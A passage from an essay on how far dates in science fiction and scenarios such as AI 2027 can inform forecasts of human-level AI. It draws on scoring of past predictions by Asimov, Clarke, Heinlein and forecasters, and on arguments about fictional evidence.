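Rucker's other objection was to the standard of plausibility itself, since science changes a great deal over time. He argued that a Mundane writer in the year 1000 might have wanted stories only about alchemy, the papacy and the Black Death. (The Black Death came more than three centuries later, but this doesn't affect his argument.) Alchemy is a good example because it shows how a rule of plausibility can fail in both directions. The medieval writer would have excluded aeroplanes, which people later built, and allowed stories about turning lead into gold with a philosopher's stone, which nobody has done.

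The argument is strongest against stories set in the distant future, which Ryman also wanted for the *Interzone* issue. It is weaker against a story set three years ahead, because most of what will exist then already exists in some form. But a plausibility rule can fail even over a short period if one field is moving quickly. ChatGPT, for example, appeared fifteen years after goatchurch wanted to get rid of thinking computers.

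Rucker also misjudged the rules. He had described his novel *Software* as thoroughly Mundane because everything in it could well happen. A reader named Sean pointed out in the comments that the novel was about conscious robots and downloaded minds, both of which the *Interzone* form barred, and Rucker admitted the mistake.

Julian Todd replied to Rucker in the same thread that most science fiction was repetitive. He compared it to the national museum in Bangkok, where every statue he saw in the first four rooms was of the Buddha in one of three postures. Devotees could no doubt see subtle differences, but Todd thought that if he had been king of Thailand, he would have made artists carve something else for one week a year. In most science fiction, he complained, characters broke physical laws, received help from aliens or downloaded their brains into cyberspace to avoid the future that science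 leads us to expect. He wanted stories in which that future comes and there is "no lifeboat".

Todd's argument concerns the mix of stories and does not require every one to be plausible. One novel in which the heroes escape into cyberspace misleads nobody, but if nearly all novels end that way, readers see a very lopsided sample of futures. Rucker called this the most cogent defence of Mundane fiction he had seen and conceded the point. He still preferred to write what he called escape literature, although he also regarded time travel and telepathy as tools for exploring the mind. He thought likely and miserable futures were already in the news, and he suspected governments of using bad news to frighten people.

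Other writers were also only half persuaded. James Patrick Kelly, quoted in Futurismic's *Reassessing the mundane* (2008), sympathised with the movement but would not join it because many of his favourite stories broke its rules. When the *Interzone* issue came out, a reviewer in Vector, the journal of the British Science Fiction Association, thought the best story's strengths had little to do with its being Mundane. In the accompanying editorial, *Mundane-SF*, Tidhar, Yarbro and colleagues (2008) tried to move on from prohibitions and asked for believable futures about "real social change".

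By Locus' second interview, *Geoff Ryman* (2011), Ryman thought Mundane fiction might be over as a working movement. He still blamed television for avoiding change. He said that producers who followed their scientific advisers would have to reimagine society as well as the machines, which they were unwilling to do for a popular audience.

### Le Guin and Robinson on describing the present

In her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a novel about a planet whose people have no fixed sex, Ursula K. Le Guin wrote that "science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She explained that the novel was a thought experiment, a method physicists also use, and that it was meant to describe something about people now. She was not predicting that everyone would have no fixed sex in a millennium or so.

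She also explained why extrapolation tends to end in disaster. She compared a writer who purifies one present trend and extends it into the future to a scientist who feeds mice huge doses of a food additive to find out what small doses do to people. The result, she wrote, is almost always cancer. The comparison suggests one way a story's date can mislead, since writers intensify trends for dramatic effect and can do so by making them happen faster. If many of them do this, the dates in AI stories will be too early on average, even when the trend is real.

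The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson takes a position between Heinlein's and Le Guin's. In a 2016 essay for Scientific American, *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, he argued that a story is both a possible future and a metaphor for the present. He compared the two to the paired photographs in a stereoscope, which create an impression of depth when viewed together. For example, "Computers are taking over" can be both a forecast and an expression of how life feels today.

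Robinson thought single predictions were of little use. Because the future is open, he argued, readers need the whole range of predictions, from mass extinction to a stable utopia. Hirt and Markman's results, described earlier, support this advice. A reader who follows it would treat the date in any one novel as one of many possible dates.

He was also sceptical of trend lines. Many processes, such as the growth of a deer population on a new island, follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as resources run out. He thought Moore's law, the steady shrinking of components on computer chips, was just the straightest part of such a curve.

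He may well be right, but the shape of the curve does not reveal when it will flatten. If y is the current level, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, a logistic process grows at a proportional rate of

r × (1 − y/K).

At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as at the start, and at 10% it is 90% as fast. Someone who watches only the early part can hardly tell how high the ceiling is. Progress in AI will presumably level off one day, but it could do so below human ability or far above it.

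Robinson nevertheless dismissed the singularity as a prediction, writing that it "ignores many realities of the brain, computers, will, agency and history". He rolled his eyes at warnings about it from people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He preferred to read it as a metaphor in which the artificial intelligence that people fear is science itself, a collective and mechanical force that seems to have escaped human control.

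Ten years later, AI has not taken over the world, and anyone who told Robinson that it would do so very soon was wrong if they meant by now. But his reasons for dismissing the idea are now much weaker. The singularity idea centers on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier, suggests that this loop is already running and is no longer just a metaphor, though it may still run out of data, chips or ideas.

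The essay also has an internal tension, because Robinson held that forecasting is basically guesswork, which should count against confident dismissals as much as confident predictions. To get round this, he relied on the rule that what can't happen won't happen. He gave reasons for applying it to interstellar travel, including cosmic radiation and people's dependence on the microbes around them, but for AI he only listed the realities that the prediction ignores. Like the *Interzone* checklist, the rule depends on sound judgement about what can't happen.

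### Stories meant to make a technology arrive

Neal Stephenson, who wrote *Snow Crash*, thought the trouble with science fiction was its lack of ambition. In a 2011 essay, *Innovation Starvation*, he complained that the United States no longer seemed able to do big things such as the Apollo programme. When he made the same complaint at a conference, Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, told him that writers were the ones who had been slacking off.

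Stephenson responded with Project Hieroglyph, which the university's Center for Science and the Imagination took on. He used "hieroglyph" to mean a simple, recognisable image of an invention, such as Isaac Asimov's robots or Heinlein's rockets, that many engineers can work towards without lengthy explanations. The project paired writers with scientists and engineers and led to an anthology in 2014. Stephenson's story is about a 20-kilometre-high steel tower, an idea he had worked on with a structural engineer.

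The tower in Stephenson's story follows the rules of the Mundane Manifesto, since it stands on Earth and needs no new physics. But Ryman and Todd wanted plausible stories because they thought the likely future was uncomfortable and readers should face it, while Stephenson wanted them so that somebody would build the inventions. A date in a story like his is closer to a target than to a forecast. The writer could count the story a success if the technology came ten years after that date but would otherwise have come thirty years after it.

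Readers should therefore treat the date with some caution. It is a writer's, and perhaps an engineer's, estimate of when the work could be finished if people made the effort. It doesn't account for whether they will, and nobody is building the tower. If a reader thinks the tower has a 2% chance of being seriously started this decade, and a 50% chance of being finished within twenty years of such a start, then the possibility of a start this decade adds only about one percentage point to its chances of standing by 2050.

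Companies have commissioned similar stories. Intel's *The Tomorrow Project Anthology* grew out of a scheme in which scientists and other experts in Seattle chose five stories about current research in fields such as robotics, computer vision and synthetic biology. The editors favoured stories that explored a present technology "in its future form" and raised questions about its effect on people. Such stories start from real technology, but a company that sells the technology has an interest in making it seem near and desirable.

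### Setting a story in a future that keeps changing

Some writers have found the near future hard to write about because they expect too much to happen in it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to it soon. The SF Encyclopedia lists several novels that avoid the problem by ending before the singularity takes off.

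io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?* reported on a panel about the singularity at the World Science Fiction Convention. Jo Walton, one of the panelists, worried that belief in the singularity was spoiling stories about the future for everyone else. She did not expect a singularity. She compared predicting one to noticing that people could travel at 30 miles an hour a century ago and 400 miles an hour fifty years ago, and concluding that they should now be travelling at the speed of light. Another panelist, Robert Charles Wilson, called the singularity "just one answer" to the question of where technology is going.

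The difficulty of imagining life among superintelligent machines gives writers a reason to choose an early date that has nothing to do with likelihood. A novelist may set her book in the last few years before the machines arrive so that she can write about characters who still have jobs and ordinary conversations.

News can also overtake a book. In 2013 Stross abandoned the third novel in his near-future *Halting State* series after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance undermined its plot. In the introduction to its June issue, *Sci Phi Journal* (2025) raised the same worry about society, that advances might outstrip "our ability to adapt". An author's forecasts can also change, and redating the story to match can take too much rewriting, as it did with *AI 2027*.

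Publishing adds a further delay for novels. Suppose a writer starts a book in 2024 and sets it in 2029 because human-level AI seems about five years away. If the book comes out in 2026, its first readers find a story set three years ahead. Even if she meant the date as a serious estimate, her estimate was five years, and she made it before the events of 2025.

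## How accurate writers' dates have been

A reader who moves her estimate towards a writer's date is misled only if that date is less accurate than her original estimate. Anyone can check the accuracy of writers' dates once enough of them have passed. Most systematic checks so far cover predictions that science fiction writers made in essays and interviews. Dates in stories are harder to judge because a novelist may include a Moon base to serve the plot, whether or not she expects one by that date.

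### Scoring a date

The natural measure of a date is its error:

error = year the technology arrived − year the writer gave.

A positive error means the writer's date was too early. If the technology still doesn't exist, we know only the minimum error. In 1960 Arthur C. Clarke imagined factories with thermonuclear reactors extracting metals from the sea, "perhaps before the end of this century". That date is at least 26 years early and could turn out to be a century early.

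Simple lists of hits and misses make writers look more prone to early dates than they are, because writers often predict that something will happen *by* a certain year. A scorer marks "by 2014" as correct whether the technology arrived in 2013 or in 1980, so a date that was decades too late can count as a hit, while a date that was too early counts as a miss.

Many predictions have no date, so they can't be late. In 1964, for example, Clarke told the BBC that surgeons in Edinburgh might "one day" operate on patients in New Zealand. Others are too vague to settle. Robert Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth twelve years later would count if Heinlein meant any human spaceflight, but in the surrounding passage ordinary old people retire to the Moon.

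People also remember correct predictions better than wrong ones. Smithsonian magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like* calls Asimov "nearly spot-on with a few predictions", but almost anyone who makes enough predictions will get a few nearly right. A fair scorer has to collect the predictions before learning which ones came true.

A story's date may not be a prediction. Philip K. Dick set *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) in 1992, and some later editions moved it to 2021 without changing the androids. Asimov denied having any gift for prophecy, according to the British magazine Big Issue. He cited his story "Everest", in which no one would ever climb the mountain. It appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit.

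### What Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein predicted in essays

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the most useful scoring of science fiction writers' predictions. Karnofsky wanted past thinkers who were not famous for having been right. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions.

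In about eight weeks, Arb's researchers searched 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and took no predictions from the fiction. They judged whether each prediction had come true and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). They also separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its effects on the economy or culture. Arb offered readers $5 for each error they found in the data.

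The table gives the share of predictions that came true, among those that looked at least 30 years ahead and had a clear outcome. The last row covers only technology predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5 and a definite date.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Technology only | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
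| Difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, technology, dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

Only the last row is much of a test of dates. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the scorers usually filled in the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The first three rows therefore mainly show whether things happened rather than when. In the last row, 11 of the 18 predictions came true. Asimov got five out of six right, but with so few predictions, his underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

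The three writers predicted technology more accurately than its economic and cultural effects. Of their predictions about technology, 51% came true. Subtracting those from the totals leaves 173 predictions about economic and cultural effects, of which 35% came true.

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's unserious. Heinlein made outlandish claims about space travel, and many of his correct predictions ruled out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Karnofsky called the three collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless". In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) similarly concludes that they weren't great but weren't terrible.

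Karnofsky had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common objection was that nobody can foresee such things. But he published the full data and acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for a good score.

The writer Dan Luu looked at futurists from a Wikipedia list and judged their record quite bad, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. A reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, suggests that he evaluated track records very differently. Judgments of a single prediction can also vary. Arb's scorers first gave Heinlein credit for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. When a reader objected, they changed the verdict to ambiguous, but the reader still considered it a clear miss.

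The choice of writers may also have inflated the results. Authors whose futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to be remembered as classic writers, in which case the Big Three would be better than typical science fiction writers at predicting technology.

### Asimov's visit to 2014

*Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), a *New York Times* article, described life fifty years ahead. It is unusually easy to score because all its claims are about the same year.

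| Asimov's claim about 2014 | What had happened | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will use a phone's screen to see callers, study documents and read books | Smartphones had done all this for several years | Right | Right, though slightly late |
| Only uncrewed ships will have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition "in the works" | Landers and rovers had reached Mars, and NASA hoped to send people in the 2030s | Right, but "in the works" is vague | Right |
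| Ground vehicles will increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface | Cars still had wheels, and a few magnetic trains floated about a centimetre above their tracks | Wrong | At least 12 years early, as of 2026 |
| Robots "will neither be common nor very good" | Factories had more than a million, and some homes had robot vacuum cleaners | Mostly right, depending on "common" | Right |

Two of the three successes come from restraint. In 1964, Asimov did not predict that people would be on Mars or that every home would have a capable robot, though both predictions were tempting at the time.

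Visitors to the 1964 fair could already try a video phone, though Asimov added the idea of reading books on one. Gizmodo's *50 years ago, Isaac Asimov predicted what 2014 would look like* recalls that he also saw an underground house there and called it "a sign of the future", but few people moved underground. Both inventions existed in 1964, so the difference was whether people wanted them. Scientific American (2014) similarly concluded from the article that technology had been easier to foresee than human nature.

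Asimov's fiction portrayed the same period very differently. In "Runaround", a story in *I, Robot* (1950), two engineers take an intelligent, talking robot to a mining station on Mercury in 2015. A reader would have formed roughly correct expectations about robots from the essay, but would have expected them far too early from the story. Asimov needed a capable robot because the plot depends on a conflict between the laws built into it.

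### Dates for thinking machines

Vernor Vinge's most famous date also comes from an essay. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years of the window remain. The prediction was a modest commitment, because the window is 25 years wide and "surprised" could mean a probability of 5% or of 25%. Still, it was bold in 1993, and Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027.

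In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), humanity vanishes in the twenty-third century, perhaps through a singularity. Asimov put robots much earlier in his fiction than in his essay, while Vinge put the singularity about two centuries later in his novel than in his essay. No simple correction would therefore turn a story's date into its author's forecast.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no sign that people who predict AI place it just inside their own lifetimes. They took a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and compared the predicted years with the years in which the predictors could expect to die. The pattern is commonly suspected because predictors may want to be alive to enjoy AI. If it existed, a writer's date would depend more on her age than on the state of computing.

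More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, for instance, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The midpoint of Vinge's window was also about 25 years away when he wrote. Anyone who predicted human-level AI in twenty years, every year from 1950 to 2000, would have been too early every time. But a long run of premature predictions doesn't show that the next one will be premature.

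The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were less accurate for 2019 than for 2009, according to Karnofsky's summary of two later assessments. Roughly as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky considers Kurzweil too aggressive overall.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

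Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, forecast AI's development year by year. Later reviewers, including his co-authors, have mostly judged it favourably. They credit him with anticipating chatbots, models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on AI chip exports.

At least one of his dates was too late rather than too early. He expected AI to match expert humans in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022, about three years sooner. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which is much harder to score and has not clearly happened.

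When Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027*, he wrote that he had planned to continue his 2021 story all the way to AGI but "chickened out". The favourable grades therefore cover only the part of the future he felt able to describe. His post also became well known partly because its early predictions held up. Nobody has systematically scored the scenarios that other bloggers wrote in 2021, so the selection bias that Karnofsky tried to avoid applies here.

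*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each measure a pace, where 100% means that events are moving as fast as the story predicted and 50% means half as fast. They got their overall figure of 65% for 2025 by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want one topic to count for so much.

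The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on a test of software repairs rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. A leading company was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the scenario's $18 billion.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, which may account for part of the improvement. They judged the section on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, to be very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort. Their largest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would be to the public, although they suspect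 they chose a poor measure.

If reality moves at a constant p times the story's pace, an event set T months after publication arrives after T/p months, so the error grows the further ahead the event is set. At a pace of 75%, an event set four months after publication would be only about six weeks late. But superintelligence, which comes 32 months after publication in one ending, would take nearly 43 months, moving it from December 2027 to the autumn of 2028.

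*Checking in on AI-2027* found in September 2025 that progress was roughly one month behind the scenario. The predictions it checked were for August, four months after publication, so a one-month delay meant progress was at about 80% of the predicted pace. The check could still sound approving because little time had passed for a delay to build up.

Outside graders have broadly agreed with the authors. Johannes Haus, a consultant who turned the scenario into 66 testable claims, put the pace at about 70% of the scenario's until November 2026, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The article judged the scenario largely right about revenue, electricity use, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory change. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were also weak at predicting these kinds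 of change.

Events have run somewhat behind the story, as its writers had told readers to expect. At publication, Astral Codex Ten suggested treating it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving faster. Readers who remembered that advice would not have been misled by the pace so far, but those who took the date in the title literally probably expected too much too soon.

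### Comparison with forecasters

Forecasters who were more cautious than Kokotajlo have often done worse. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

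| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
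| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last row is the only one in which people named a year for a milestone. The researchers answered in December 2024, less than two years before the milestone was reached, and their median was about 28 years too late, an error few novelists have matched over so short a period.

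Todd's comparison is informal, and its results favour a view he had already argued for in 2025, that AGI might arrive by 2030. He also reports that his own forecasts were mostly too slow, and that he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. But forecasters in a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* overestimated the best score on the software repair test, expecting it to reach 88% by the end of 2025 when it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

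Hit rates are less helpful for comparing writers with professionals. The annual State of AI Report, produced by investors and researchers, got 33 of its 69 year-ahead predictions fully right, or 48%. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, professional futurists of the 1960s, got about 45% right in *The Year 2000*, close to Asimov's 44% and Clarke's 47%. The rates are probably similar because people who want to be interesting, whatever their skill, avoid predictions that are almost certain, which would be dull, or almost impossible, which would be embarrassing.

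### Whether the errors run early or late

Whether writers' dates were too early or too late seems to depend on the technology. Writers were often too early about space. Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, but only a handful of probes had landed there by then. Writers could be much too late about information technology. In Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), people in the twenty-first century still have to visit a specialist library to look up a star's catalogue number. This may be because space travel stayed expensive and depended on governments, while computing became cheap enough for individuals to buy.

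Twentieth-century predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed were too early. Over the past two years, though, most people have underestimated AI progress. A reader who moved in April 2025 from the superforecasters' view towards that of *AI 2027* would so far have become more accurate about AI's abilities and the industry's revenue, but less accurate about how quickly governments and the public would react.

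That comparison rests on a single scenario, *AI 2027*, which was carefully developed as a forecast. The writing that scored better elsewhere, chiefly Asimov's essays, was also written as prediction, and it included only six difficult claims about technology that came with dates. No comparable scoring exists for dates in novels. The main test of *AI 2027* is also still to come, because its AI doesn't overtake human researchers until 2027.

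## Arguments over whether fiction may inform a forecast

Even if a writer's past dates have been fairly accurate, readers must still decide whether the writer's new novel gives them any reason to change their forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it gives them almost none. According to *Generalization from fictional evidence*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, he coined that term in a 2003 talk. It means drawing conclusions about the real world from things a writer invented for a story. Yudkowsky made the full argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who defend fiction mostly accept that it is poor evidence but argue that forecasters can use it in other ways.

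### Stories without probabilities

Yudkowsky points out that a storyteller has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship with a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% chance of a crowbar and a 45% chance of a black disc from Stonehenge. A story's author has to settle details as small as the colour of an earring, even if the characters are unsure of them.

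A novelist may think that human-level AI has a 10% chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, but her plot needs a single year. If she chooses 2030, her readers can't recover those probabilities from the story.

Writers can partly avoid this problem by telling several stories. *AI 2027* has two endings, and planners often ask for a best, a middle and a worst case. But a set of scenarios doesn't come with probabilities. *Scenario forecasting*, a section of an OTexts forecasting textbook, warns that each scenario-based forecast may have a low probability of coming true. If three scenarios put human-level AI in 2028, 2040 and 2090, a reader may give each a one in three chance, even if their writers think 2040 is far more likely than the other two.

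Yudkowsky allows that an author's choices can be some evidence, and he illustrates this with a mistake of his own. Somebody doubted that brain-computer interfaces would add much to intelligence, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a technologically advanced but not very powerful character in Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone who doesn't exist. All he could properly say was that Vinge had chosen to depict Blumenthal that way, for reasons that might have had nothing to do with Vinge's best forecast.

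Bayes' rule shows how much such a choice should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. She then comes across a new novel that sets its arrival five years ahead. To update, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier such a novel is to be written if AI really is near than if it is not. If the chances are 50% and 40%, the ratio is 1.25, and

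new odds = 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125,

new probability = 0.3125 / 1.3125 ≈ 24%.

The novel should raise her estimate by about four percentage points. To reach 50%, she would need a ratio of 4.

The ratio of 1.25 is invented, but the true figure is unlikely to be much larger, because writers also produce such stories when AI is not near. In *Terminator 2* (1991), for example, a military AI starts a nuclear war in August 1997. The ratio could even be below 1 if novelists who expect AI soon find the near future too hard to imagine, as Vinge said many did, and set their books somewhere else.

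Reading more novels may add little evidence, because novelists follow the same news and read one another. Ten independent stories with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 each would multiply the odds by about 9.3 and raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 70%. When the stories share sources, the tenth may add almost nothing to the first. Even the first may add nothing if the reader already knows the news that inspired it, because she has already counted that evidence.

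### Good stories and likely futures

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He called this good-story bias. Films often show heroes fighting off monsters or robots, but hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning. Bostrom thought sudden extinction might be much more probable, though it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". He suggested that people who suspect they have this bias should give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

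Following this advice could move a reader's forecast in either direction. Many kinds of delay would make dull stories, such as a shortage of electrical transformers or ten years of slightly better chatbots, so correcting for the bias could make her expect AI later. But AI could also arrive in 2029 as an ordinary office product that nobody fights over. This would make a poor film too, and giving it more credence would make her expect AI sooner.

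Bostrom's argument also supposes that readers are biased, and a reader who corrects for a bias she doesn't have will make her forecast worse. The evidence for this bias is weak for beliefs about dates and probabilities. The surveys of science fiction audiences found only small links between absorption and belief, and *The Day After* did not consistently make Americans think nuclear war more likely.

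The physicist and novelist John Cramer listed further conflicts between storytelling and prophecy in 1990. He argued that a technology that is too powerful ruins the suspense, and that readers get lost if the future stops resembling the present. He added that a writer has to follow a few characters, while real revolutions involve thousands of important people, and that the characters can't be much more intelligent than the writer. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the list in 2006 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and said he would love to see a more detailed analysis.

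These constraints could make a story's date too late or too early. To keep the world recognisable, a novelist may weaken the AI or leave it out, so that her 2040 looks too much like today. Another may have one genius build in a summer what would take several companies ten years, because the story needs a small cast. Cramer's list is a good reason to distrust the dates in novels, but it doesn't show how to correct them.

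Hanson was kinder to part of the genre in *The Economics of Science Fiction*. He observed that academics avoid the more distant future because it is so hard to say anything rigorous about it, which leaves most of the discussion to science fiction. Hard science fiction is the small part of the genre whose writers try to stay realistic, and he credited a loose community around it with working on projections that fit the best current understanding of the world.

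That defence is fair where fiction is the only source available. It was more persuasive for AI before researchers began surveying thousands of specialists and forecasting sites began collecting predictions. Readers can now find many dates for human-level AI with probabilities attached, so they have little need to take one from a novel.

### Finding possibilities and skipping the search

Yudkowsky's second argument is that people can go wrong before they estimate any probability, when they choose which possibility to consider. Someone who asks whether AI will keep humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one detailed possibility out of an enormous number without any reason to. He describes this as jumping to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering.

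A bit of evidence, in this sense, doubles the odds. An extremely improbable claim might start at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence in its favour, the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Nine more bits make them 128 to 1, or more than 99%. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim plausible enough that people might reasonably argue about it, and someone who takes the claim from a film starts arguing without that evidence.

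Starting from a film also affects which questions people ask. Yudkowsky compares it to letting the other side set the terms of a negotiation. After *The Matrix*, people ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and forget that there are many possible kinds of AI. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* Similarly, people who debate whether a novel's machine could exist by 2029 may never ask which simpler systems would have to come first, or whether something different might matter sooner.

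In *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, accepted that fiction provides little evidence but argued that it can provide insight. For Dai, one main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given a non-negligible probability. Such insight is useful to people because, unlike an ideal reasoner, they lack the time and brainpower to work out every consequence of their beliefs. Dai reported that insights from one 1992 work of fiction had greatly influenced his life.

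An insight can properly change a forecast by more than the novel in the first calculation did. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 by the routes she has considered. A novel then makes her think of AI that speeds up AI research, which she had overlooked. She looks into it and decides that this route has a 10% chance of succeeding by 2040, independently of the others. Her new estimate is

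1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%.

Her estimate has moved eight percentage points, though she hasn't treated the novel as evidence. She reached 10% through her own investigation, and she could have got the idea from a lecture instead.

But if Bostrom is right about what makes a good story, a reader of twenty AI novels will learn many ways AI could arrive but few ways it could be delayed. Each route she adds makes her forecast earlier, though each addition may be reasonable on its own. To compensate, she could look for a dull obstacle whenever a novel gives her an exciting route.

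One commenter on Dai's post thought it natural that fiction would be a main source of insight about things that don't exist yet. Another replied that it would not be "in a sane world", where people would ask directly what could happen instead of what setting would suit an entertaining story. The first agreed that deliberate analysis would be ideal, but said that most people in the discussion would never have come across certain ideas if they had waited for serious studies. Such studies now exist, at least for AI.

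### Films remembered as precedents

Yudkowsky's third argument is that people can reject a film as prophecy and still reason from it as if it had happened somewhere. Such a film, he wrote, "is not believed, but it is cognitively available." Viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day the machines attack. Yet when he mentioned building a very intelligent AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He thought they might have asked about the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state in the same tone.

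He thought that people also form categories from what they see on screen. After watching a few of the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, viewers expect anyone with a computer in their brain to be cold too. This stereotype is based on no evidence, because nobody has ever met a Borg.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people lose track of where an idea came from. *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) cites a 2003 experiment by Marsh and colleagues in which participants read stories containing information the researchers had invented, then claimed to have known it beforehand. In the same way, a reader could pick up a date from a novel, forget the novel, and later have the impression that experts expect AI around 2030.

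Yudkowsky's own example, however, suggests that films influence what people think AI will be like more than when they expect it. *Terminator 2* gave its huge audience an exact date six years ahead, and he saw no sign that viewers took it seriously. The conversations he describes were about robot armies and nuclear war, not timing. He also relied on his experience of such conversations and on laboratory findings about single words, and did not test viewers' beliefs before and after a film.

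*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), another LessWrong post, recommends that readers treat their reaction to a story, rather than its invented events, as evidence about themselves. Suppose a reader finishes a novel set in 2030, stops suspending disbelief, and finds that she can't say why its AI could not exist by then. She has learned nothing about AI, but she has discovered that she had little reason to be confident in a later date.

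A commenter on that post warned that readers absorb a writer's ideas about cause and effect along with the emotion. Readers who enjoy a happy ending may come to favour what the hero did to bring it about, even if it would never work in reality. Similarly, a reader of a novel in which a bigger data centre produces a conscious machine may learn that the prospect frightens her, but she should not conclude that a bigger data centre would have that effect.

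### What dates and details can expose

Writers of dated scenarios defend detail for a different reason. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said that trying to describe a whole future made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. A vague claim such as "AI will transform the military in the 2030s" is hard to check, but a writer who says a particular system will enter service in March 2031 has to work out who ordered it and when.

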